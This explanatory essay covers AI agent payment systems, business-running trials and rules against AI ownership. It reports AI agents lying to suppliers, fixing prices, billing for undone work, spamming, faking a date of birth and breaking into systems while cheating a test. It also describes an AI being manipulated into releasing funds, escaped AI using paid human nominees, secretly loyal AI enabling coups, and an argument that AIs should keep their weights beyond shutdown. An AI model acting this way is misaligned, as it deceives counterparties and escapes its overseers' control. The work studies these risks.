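Since 2025, payment companies have been building ways for AI agents to buy things. The two largest card networks announced Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay in April 2025. Both give an agent a digital token to use in place of a cardholder's card number. The issuing bank has already identified the cardholder, so each purchase has a known customer behind it.

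Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, describes four other systems, which differ in how closely they tie the agent to a person:

| System | Backers | How an agent pays | Is there an identified person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google | The user signs an authorisation that the seller can check | Usually, if the account behind it belongs to a known customer |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | The user completes a purchase inside a conversation with an AI assistant | Usually, for the same reason |
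| MPP | Stripe and Tempo | One program pays another for a service, such as computing | It depends on the account or wallet that pays |
| x402 | Coinbase | The agent pays from a digital wallet as part of a web request | Not necessarily |

AP2 relies on signed "mandates", which set out what the agent may do and within what limits. Ana could sign one that let Larkfield's system buy up to 2,000 litres of diesel below a certain price. The mandate would prove that somebody with the right key gave permission, but not that Ana considered the purchase. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

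She has good reason not to think about each purchase. CryptoSlate estimates that for someone whose time is worth $25 an hour, approving a payment by hand costs between 3 and 10 cents. That is more than the price of a one-cent purchase, so people will tend to set a spending limit and let the agent buy within it.

With x402, the agent's software requests something from a website, such as a page of data. The site replies with a price, and the software sends its request again with a signed payment attached. A third company, called a facilitator, checks the payment and records it on a blockchain. None of these steps requires identifying the wallet's owner. Public registries let people declare that an agent is theirs, but Hodge finds that most don't and that nobody verifies the claims.

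x402 payments are still tiny. Hodge traced about $52.7 million across 198.9 million transactions from May 2025 to September 2026, or roughly 26 cents each. The total fell by about half when he excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten customers.

The blockchain doesn't show whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made a payment, so Hodge applied two tests to the remaining $25.6 million. The looser one counted any wallet that made small payments of varying size. The stricter one counted only those that did so for months and either appeared in a public registry of agents or paid more than one seller. The agents' share was 0.6 to 7.5 per cent, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over the whole period. The true share could be higher, because both tests exclude any agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price.

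Other counts show that payment totals can easily mislead. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by a16z crypto, an investor in the industry, starts with a reported $24 million in 30 days. Only $3 million of that appeared on the blockchain, and $1.6 million remained after an analyst removed wallets trading with themselves. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted $2.33 billion in August 2026 on one blockchain, but nearly all of it was a single program moving money between blockchains.

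Of the x402 money that Hodge traced, 99.6 per cent was in USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer can freeze it, so agents that pay this way currently depend on a company that can cut them off. Identifying which agents to cut off would be harder, because their payments are too small to trigger most checks on large sums and too frequent for checks designed around human customers.

### AI agents that have controlled money

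A wallet in an AI agent's name may still be under a person's control. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after talking to it on X. A stranger then launched a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, people sent some to the chatbot's wallet, and the chatbot praised it to its followers. The price soared, and the wallet's holdings were soon worth more than $1 million on paper.

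Truth Terminal was more like a celebrity with a manager than an owner in the sense used here. The chatbot wrote the messages that made it famous, but Ayrey reviewed its posts and controlled the wallet, and other people created the currency and drove up its price.

Freysa, an AI agent in an online game, had more direct control over less money. In November 2024 the game's organisers told it to guard a prize fund and never release it. Players paid for each message they sent, which made the fund grow. After 481 failed attempts, a player persuaded the agent to hand over about $47,000. The agent made that decision, but people had written its instructions, set up the wallet and supplied the money. An AI system that people can persuade to give away its money wouldn't keep it for long, although newer systems may be harder to fool.

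Neither agent earned its money by running a business. Developers and outside evaluators also test whether AI systems could raise money and pay for their own computing without human help.

### A person paid to sign

An AI system that wanted an ordinary bank account could pay a person to open it. This is the main weakness of every check that ends by identifying a person. FinCEN forbids companies from naming "nominees" or "straw men" as their beneficial owners. But a bank may rely on what the company tells it unless it has reason to doubt the information, and it may accept a photocopy of the stand-in's driving licence.

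Colin's form might even be partly true if an AI system is behind him. He holds all of Larkfield's shares, and there is no hidden person whose name belongs on the form, as there would be if he were a nominee for a drug dealer. But his claim to run the company would be false. To catch that, the bank would have to find out who makes the decisions, perhaps by asking Colin why Larkfield bought six vans last month.

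Ordinary shell companies show how easy it is to find someone who will sign for a company. In 1998 Andrew Edwards reviewed the Channel Islands' finance industry for the British government and found that the 575 or so residents of one island, Sark, held about 15,000 company directorships. A director with a thousand companies can't be running them, but the arrangement met the companies' needs for years.

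The firms that set up companies haven't always asked many questions either. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and wrote to more than 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it didn't ask for any identity documents. Rules have changed since then, so the figures may be out of date, but they suggest that firms' checks can be much looser than the law requires.

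A human who uses a nominee has some protection against betrayal. The nominee may sign an undated resignation letter and a declaration that he holds the shares on the real owner's behalf. If he tries to keep the company, the owner can fill in the date or go to court. An AI system can't be a party to such a declaration because it isn't a legal person, but Fernhill could be. If Colin held his Larkfield shares on Fernhill's behalf, a court might order him to hand them over, so one ownerless company could make nominees more reliable for many other companies.

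The nominees could still go to the police. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year. If an AI system uses 50 nominees, the chance that none of them goes to the police that year is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 1,000 nominees, it is practically zero. A large group of companies therefore couldn't stay secret for long, but it might not need to. If each nominee knew about only one company, the group would lose about 20 of its 1,000 companies a year and could replace them.

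Investigators would also have less to gain from each confession. A corrupt official's nominee can lead them to the official, whose arrest ends the scheme. Colin could lead them to an account and a server. They could freeze the account and switch off the server, but that would help only if the system had no copies elsewhere.

Banks may do better by monitoring how accounts are used. FATF describes an Indian exchange that noticed a group of customers who all received stablecoins, sold them immediately and withdrew the money. Several used the same device. Investigators found that the customers were Indians working in scam centres in Southeast Asia and sending their pay home. They were real people with real documents, so an identity check alone wouldn't have revealed what connected them.

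An AI system that ran a hundred companies through a hundred nominees might leave similar traces, such as payment orders from the same servers or invoices with the same odd wording. But a hundred honest courier firms that all rented the same AI manager would leave those traces too. As more companies hand their accounts to a few popular AI systems, banks will find it harder to tell which companies still have a person in charge.

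## What happened when AI systems were given businesses to run

All the stories about automated economies assume that firms run by AI will outcompete firms run by people. If they didn't, Ruth could hire a human manager for Larkfield and keep her customers. Since 2025, researchers have tested this assumption by letting AI systems run small businesses, both simulated and real. The systems have improved quickly, but every company lost money in a real-world trial that ended in December 2026.

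### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office's chat system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler without Claudius knowing. Claudius was told in its instructions that it was the "owner" and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, though the published version leaves the starting balance blank. In the terms used here, Claudius was a manager, because other people owned the money and the fridge.

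The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discounts but brought them back within days. On 1 April it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

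Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. By December 2025 Claudius had shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss had become rare. Anthropic had also given it software that showed what each item had cost, and had required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, so the improvement didn't come from better models alone.

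Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic noted that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Replacing a human director with a second AI system could carry the same risk. If Ana handed her job at Larkfield to another copy of its manager, the copy might approve the same mistakes.

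People still stocked the shelves, and Claudius couldn't pay suppliers without asking a person first. People also had to step in when its judgement failed. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract for onions that a 1958 American law forbids, and Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. During a vote on the AI chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that the colleague who had suggested it was now the chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to take control back from him.

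Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters bankrupted an AI-run machine in their newsroom by talking the system into giving away its entire stock. An AI manager that strangers can fool this easily is more likely to ruin Ruth's company than to take it from her.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

These results are out of date, because the models are more than a year old. Newer models have been tested on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a similar business for a year. Each model starts with $500 and one vending machine. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and moves stock into the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The machine's site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.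 The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. The best score has risen by about $820 a month. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average.

But a company with hundreds of vending machines might accept a few bad decisions from a manager that costs very little. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, made $14,428 while using $104 of computing, enough to pay a human manager on $25 an hour for about four hours.

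### Lies, refunds and price-fixing

In 2025 Claudius lost money by being too generous to its customers. Several of the 2026 models made money partly by cheating their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid, reduced each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had billed it for. Grok 4.7's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had access to the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

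All this cheating was meant to benefit the business. That is closer to Drexler's worry about managers that are loyal to the firm and harm everyone else than to a story in which the manager robs its owner. Lying also wasn't necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest score and Andon Labs never caught it lying. It is less clear how these models would treat real suppliers. Under the models' instructions, only the final balance counted, and the models may have realised that the suppliers weren't real.

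Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game from July 2026 in which all the models paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell one for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the lower price, and Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

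Critch and Christiano discussed whether AI chief executives could agree to slow down before competition ruined everyone. Critch expected bargaining to succeed on simple aims, but here even a minimum price for water didn't hold. The agreement had no means of enforcement, though, because the management never intervened. Real companies that agreed to slow down could sign contracts, let inspectors in and ask governments to punish cheats.

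Behaviour also changes between versions, sometimes for the worse, so an owner who trusted one model would still have to test its replacement. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered such deals about thirty times and never took part. But GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 again showed misconduct that had partly disappeared in an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

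Losing money may make AI systems behave worse. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose, and the tools that could relieve that pressure were often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. LoPucki's criminal companies would need AI systems like these agents, which might be found running failing businesses.

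### Luna's shop

Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, sells books, candles, games and art prints. Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude models, manages the store. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, deals with suppliers and hires staff, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone.

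Luna manages Andon Market with unusual freedom but does not own it, although the shop's website calls it San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and gives Luna's title as "Owner". Andon Labs signed the three-year lease before handing the space to Luna, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. If Luna stopped paying the rent, the landlord would pursue Andon Labs. Andon Labs also formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reports.

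In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) calls this the first time an AI fired a human. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written the shop's lateness policy but forgot it and had to be reminded. After several warnings, Luna recommended dismissal. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna therefore had less power over its staff than Larkfield's AI manager, which hires drivers without human approval.

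Luna started with a budget of $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, and that it soon made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. Five months after the opening, the shop was still losing money, although its staff were content, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Many new shops lose money in their first months, so the losses don't prove that a human manager would have done better with the same budget.

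Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm with an AI manager. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a software vendor's summary, says that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 there before a GPT model replaced it. Andon Labs could replace the model because it owned the café, but nobody would have that power over a firm without owners.

### Real companies on the internet

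Online businesses have no shelves to stock or rent to pay, so they might suit AI systems better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Most of them spent the majority of their time paused, having set themselves to do nothing until a later hour. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The seven models used about $2,800 of computing, more than their combined starting money.

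A better-equipped trial followed. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon five companies each. Every company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The models had to think up their own products and deliver each order within 24 hours, and they couldn't send unsolicited messages. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports the results:

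| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent little on advertising and otherwise hardly tried, having calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, a conclusion that Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that Fable did find paying customers for its printed funeral programmes and its permit reports for builders, but that the funeral business alone lost $503.

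Fable wasn't far from breaking even. Of the people who clicked on its advertisements, 1.7 per cent bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched that rate, its average sale had stayed the same and the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, its five companies would have taken in about $1,640 and lost about $70 in total instead of about $1,000. These figures leave out the cost of computing, which Andon Labs didn't publish.

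The trial was also short and had no human competitors. Few people could think up a company and make a profit within a few days, so the losses are weak evidence of whether AI systems run businesses worse than people do. They do show that a company with no human in charge isn't yet an easy way to make money. This matters because an AI-owned firm would have to earn enough to keep its computers running.

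### Freelance work

AI systems have improved more clearly at doing jobs that somebody else has defined. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

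The index leaves out most of what running a firm involves. The client has already agreed to pay and described the work. The agent doesn't have to find the next client, turn down a bad job, collect a late payment or keep enough money for wages in a poor month. In a similar test at Larkfield, the system might have to plan one day's routes but not decide whether the company should buy a second depot.

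A score of 41.3 per cent also means that the agent fell short of the professional on almost three projects in five. A firm that sent all this work straight to its clients would probably lose many of them, but if it paid a person to check the work and redo the failures, it could still save a lot of money. This gives firms a commercial reason to keep the reviewers whom Critch expects them to drop, though the reason gets weaker as the score rises.

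### What still needed a person

People remained involved in the trials for quite different reasons:

| Trial | Task that still needed a person | Reason | Could better AI remove the need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Stocking the fridge | Physical work | Only with capable robots |
| Project Vend | Approving purchases | Trust | Yes, if the owner allows it |
| Project Vend | Stopping illegal or foolish deals | Judgement | Yes |
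| Vending-Bench 2 | None | The simulation provides the account and the deliveries | Not applicable |
| Andon Market | Serving customers and filling shelves | Physical work | Only with capable robots |
| Andon Market | Reviewing a dismissal | Trust and judgement | Yes, unless the law requires a human decision |
| Andon Market | Taking on the lease and employing the staff | Law | No, but a company can do it |
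| Andon Labs' online companies | Giving a date of birth and accepting some websites' terms | Law and trust | Not where a website requires a human |
| Remote Labor Index | Finding the client and defining the job | Judgement, which the index doesn't test | Probably |

The gap in judgement is closing fastest. Claudius promised to deliver orders while wearing a blazer; 20 months later, Fable 5.2 could invent a product, build a website and sell to strangers. Trust has grown too. In 2025 Anthropic deliberately denied Claudius any means of payment, but a year later Andon Labs gave each online company a debit card. Owners can extend such trust whenever they expect to gain from it, and they can withdraw it.

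AI managers can hire people to do physical work. Luna found its own shop staff, and the agent in Stockholm found a barista. Larkfield's system could do the same with drivers. But each worker needs a legally recognised employer that can be sued for unpaid wages, so an AI system that hires people still relies on a company.

More skill won't remove the legal gaps. However well Luna runs the shop, it can't be the tenant, because it isn't a legal person. The Delaware draft that Quinn describes wouldn't change this, since the company would still sign the lease.

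Some websites require a human, not just a company, to sign up. When one sign-up form required a date of birth, Fable refused to invent one, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms on a company's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered a made-up date of birth and continued. These forms stop only honest systems unless someone checks the answers, as banks must.

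These legal tasks also take very little time. Andon Labs had to sign Luna's lease only once in three years, and one person could enter a date of birth for a hundred companies in an afternoon. The law can therefore require a human name on every AI-run firm without making the firm noticeably slower or more expensive than its rivals. Reviewing the system's decisions takes far longer, and in most of these trials the owner, not the law, determined how much of that was done.

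## How the stories change if AI systems cannot own anything

A human name on every AI-run firm might not change how the firm behaves, so it helps to separate three barriers of increasing strength.

The weakest rule is a title ban. AI systems may not own money, land or shares, and every company must have a human owner at the end of the chain. Nobody checks who makes the decisions, so a nominee such as Colin is acceptable. An accountable-human rule also requires, as Hoel and Aguirre want, an identifiable person who really controls each firm and answers for what it does, so Colin would not qualify. An approval rule goes further and requires people to approve every large transaction, such as any over $1 million.

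Suppose most large economies adopt one of these barriers and enforce it reasonably well, while a few countries don't. The table shows, for each story, which step would fail, what could replace it, and how the story would then end.

| Story | Title ban | Accountable-human rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web 1a to 1c | No step fails, because people already own the firms. Same ending. | Boards that don't understand their firms break the law. Well-briefed directors or foreign firms replace them. Some delay. | Instant large deals fail. Firms split them up, or reviewers approve them unread. Longer delay. |
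| Production Web 1d | DAOs can't buy controlling shares. Nominees buy them instead. Brief delay. | DAOs with nobody in charge can't buy land or shares. Their developers take charge. A different, slower story. | Defended mines and factories need a signature. Persuasion and gifts may get one. Long delay, perhaps prevention. |
| Machine corporations | Companies without owners fail. Paid shareholders replace them. Nearly the same ending. | Paid shareholders fail too. The companies move abroad. Prevention at home only. | Quick transfers to sister companies fail. Many small transfers replace them. Prevention at home, with fewer gaps. |
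| An escaped AI system that funds itself | No step fails, because a wallet needs only a key. Same ending. | The system can't openly run a company. It uses theft, small purchases or somebody else's firm. Delay. | Large purchases from honest sellers fail. Theft and small purchases continue. Longer delay. |

### Who would refuse what

In Versions 1a to 1c of the Production Web, the bewildered boards that Critch describes would not satisfy the accountable-human rule, since a director who can't tell what her company is doing doesn't control it. Firms would have to find directors who could explain the company's decisions. A few questions could expose Colin, but a director who had studied a good briefing from the AI manager would be harder to expose.

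An approval rule would cost less than it seems. Suppose a careful review takes four hours, so one person can do about 500 a year. A company that makes 5,000 purchases a year of more than $1 million each would need ten reviewers. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1 million a year, while the purchases would total more than $5 billion. A half-day delay would hardly matter for a mine that takes a year to dig. It would matter to firms that trade within seconds, but if all competing firms had to wait, none would gain an advantage over the others from the delay.

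Having to wait for human decisions could put a company at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, an imagined history, describes the first companies without human workers in 2032, where human boards do something like a manager's job. Later that decade, many companies that are slow to adopt the technology go out of business because they can't compete on price.

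Reviewers also have to know what to refuse. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that people give control away rather than have it taken, and asks whether someone who acts on what a system tells them has any control. Even a well-informed reviewer sees only her own firm's deals. She might sensibly approve a well that takes a thousandth of a river's water, but if 1,000 reviewers at different firms do the same, the river runs dry. A water authority, rather than an owner, would have to add up the wells and be able to refuse the next one. The approval rule therefore prevents Critch's ending only if governments use the extra time to limit how much land, water and air the firms can use in total.

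Delay matters more in Version 1d, where the DAOs get so far because nobody has time to organise against them. Under the accountable-human rule, somebody, probably the developer, would have to take charge of each DAO. The police could arrest her, or she could lose her nerve. The story would become more like Version 1a, with a few dozen extremely rich developers at the centre.

Under the approval rule, people would readily approve the free houses but would be more likely to refuse the defended mines and factories. No approval rule covers threats against heads of state, because a threat isn't a transaction, but the DAOs need machines and materials before they can make one. If reviewers refuse in the first six months, the story may never reach its ending.

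The accountable-human rule weakens the machine-corporation story more than the others, because that story depends most on nobody being in charge. If one person can really control ten companies at most, a group of 1,000 companies would need at least 100 people, each of whom could go to prison or give evidence. A court could order each of them to stop all ten companies at once. But Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre haven't solved the problems of paid stand-ins and foreign companies, so the table's "prevention at home" assumes better enforcement than anyone has yet designed.

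An escaped AI system is different because it is already breaking the rules. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that owned nothing broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company while trying to cheat on a test. A system that earned $5,000 a month from online work and spent it on rented servers would never reach a $1 million threshold.

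The barriers would limit the AI system's growth, because it couldn't easily buy a $500 million data centre from a law-abiding seller. Its best way round them might be to manage a company for a human owner. If it offered to manage Larkfield for half the usual price and Ruth accepted, it could lawfully use the company's vans and bank account, with a human as the owner. A rule requiring an accountable human would help only if somebody checked where the new manager came from.

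### What a passive owner adds

Even if Ruth never opens a report, Larkfield still differs from an ownerless firm, because victims have a person to pursue, somebody has the right to dismiss the manager, and somebody has a claim on the profits.

Under a title ban, limited liability would usually protect Ruth, so suing her would rarely get a victim any money. The accountable-human rule would remove some of that protection. Slabe proposes another remedy, a new corporate offence for preventable harm by AI agents. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it hadn't noticed. Companies might look for such intrusions sooner if prosecutors could punish them for harm they should have prevented.

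Lawsuits are less effective when the harm exceeds everything the owner has. Ruth can lose no more than her savings, whether Larkfield's system injures one pedestrian or helps to poison a city. She may also have a good defence. Arbel and colleagues say owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted, but they expect capable AI agents to do some harmful things without asking or telling anyone.

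An owner who has neglected a company for years can still dismiss its manager, but doing so may be very expensive. Suppose Larkfield is worth $10 million with its AI manager and $2 million without it. Ruth, who owns 60 per cent of the shares, would lose $4.8 million by dismissing the manager, and rivals with the same software would take Larkfield's customers. She might still do it to stop the system from robbing her, but probably not to reduce a danger to the world that one courier firm hardly affects.

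The owners' right to dismiss AI managers is more useful if they all use it together. A government could order every courier company to return to human managers on the same day, so that none would lose customers to a competitor that kept its AI managers. It could find the owners on a register and fine those who refused, whereas it would have to seize ownerless companies one by one. But this has to happen early, because once people depend on automated firms for food, dismissing all the managers at once could starve everyone, including the owners.

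A claim on profits gives owners an income even if nobody will pay them to work. Owners spend their dividends on food and houses, which gives other firms a reason to keep producing them. Both effects weaken if the company never pays out its profits or if the owner can't spend the money. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect rich families to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly.

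They also expect charitable foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year. A foundation that earned 30 per cent a year and spent only the minimum would double its assets about every three years. Nobody owns a foundation, so a ban on AI ownership that required a human owner behind every organisation would need an exception for charities. An AI-run foundation could grow very large under that exception.

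### If the owners keep everything

If the barriers hold and the AI managers do what their owners want, the profits go to people, but not to everyone. Omar, who has lost his job as a dispatcher, owns no shares, so a law that lets only humans own shares does not help him. According to Trammell and Patel, 42 per cent of Americans owned no stock in 2022.

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because a worker can use only so much equipment. As the rich accumulated more of it, it earned less and workers earned more. Robots that could do all the work would remove that limit. Capital owners have historically received 20 to 40 per cent of income in developed countries, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 per cent.

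They measure the effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For American incomes it is 0.42 before redistribution, and for ownership of listed shares it is well over 0.9. After full automation, the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national income figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

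Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the workers' share would fall to zero only under extreme assumptions, because fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner. If a machine loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, capital can grow without limit only if it always earns more than 33 per cent a year. Otherwise capital's share of income might stop at 70 or 80 per cent. That is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, but a limit that high wouldn't help Omar much, since most income would still go to the owners of capital.

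The dispute over remedies matters more. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht answers that people would respond by saving less, so firms would have less equipment and wages would fall. Lower wages would do real harm while most people still live on them, but much less if wages have almost disappeared. Trammell and Patel later added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, though it wouldn't stop a few people from ending up with all the capital.

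Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they can supply everything anyone wants, and expects people to keep paying for things other people make. But Omar would still need someone to give him what the robots make or to hire him. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet remains under human control and the property laws of 2025. If he is right, a ban on AI systems holding title to property would stop working when people most needed it.

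### From wealth to power

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) explains why the owners might not share. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to neglect people whose work no longer brings in taxes and profits, as some oil states neglect their citizens. Only votes and the threat of revolt would still protect these people.

Oil states have turned out very differently from one another, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway did best, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

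Norway shows that people can benefit from income they didn't work for if the public owns the source and controls the government. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy its example. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a sharp rise in that share would be a warning sign.

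Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that people can have power because they can destroy things, not only because they are needed for production, and AI may spread the ability to destroy. But Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts easier to defeat. Both prospects are worrying, the first because a public that keeps its vote by threatening damage could also carry out the threat.

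A few owners or officials might also seize power outright. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. The head of an AI company could tell its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on, eventually to military robots. A plotter might not need many robots, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

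The accountable-human rule could make this danger worse. It requires one identifiable person to have real control over each firm, and the simplest way to comply is to build an AI manager that always obeys that person. Such obedience is reassuring in Ruth's forty-van firm, but much less so in one that makes military robots. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, outside experts to test for secret loyalties, and governments to buy military systems from several suppliers. An approval rule could also help if it required two people who don't answer to each other to sign the largest transactions.

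They also recommend giving several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities. But wider access has risks. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, which discusses an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that similar abilities will reach competitors and eventually openly available models. A smaller group could then disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment.

Someone who took power this way might not keep it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter has to trust the AI systems and can't easily use people to control them at the same time. If the systems were misaligned, they could take power for themselves. People would then have lost control even though the AI systems had never legally owned anything.

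### What the barriers cost

Strict rules may drive business to countries without them, as happens in Version 1c. Trammell and Patel's argument about taxes shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. She keeps her existing factories in both but builds all new ones in the low-tax country. That country will have twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, or within a year if it earns 100 per cent.

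An approval rule could have the same effect if investors found it expensive enough. The country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined, and could then threaten anyone who tried to punish it. The large economies would do better to act while they are still the biggest customers, for example by refusing to trade with any company that has no human accountable for it.

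The barriers would also remove the peaceful trade that Salib and Goldstein hope for, since AI systems would have nothing of their own to trade or lose. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than they do, arguing that a lasting peace requires each AI system to own its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computing power it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away. It also concedes that nobody can guarantee the systems' goals would stay in line with ours. If those goals diverged, people would already have given up the power to switch the systems off.

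A compromise might let an AI system keep a small account for computing time while barring it from owning land or shares. The system would have something to lose, but not enough to buy a company. The limit would have to apply to all copies of a system combined, because 100,000 copies with $10,000 each would have $1 billion between them.
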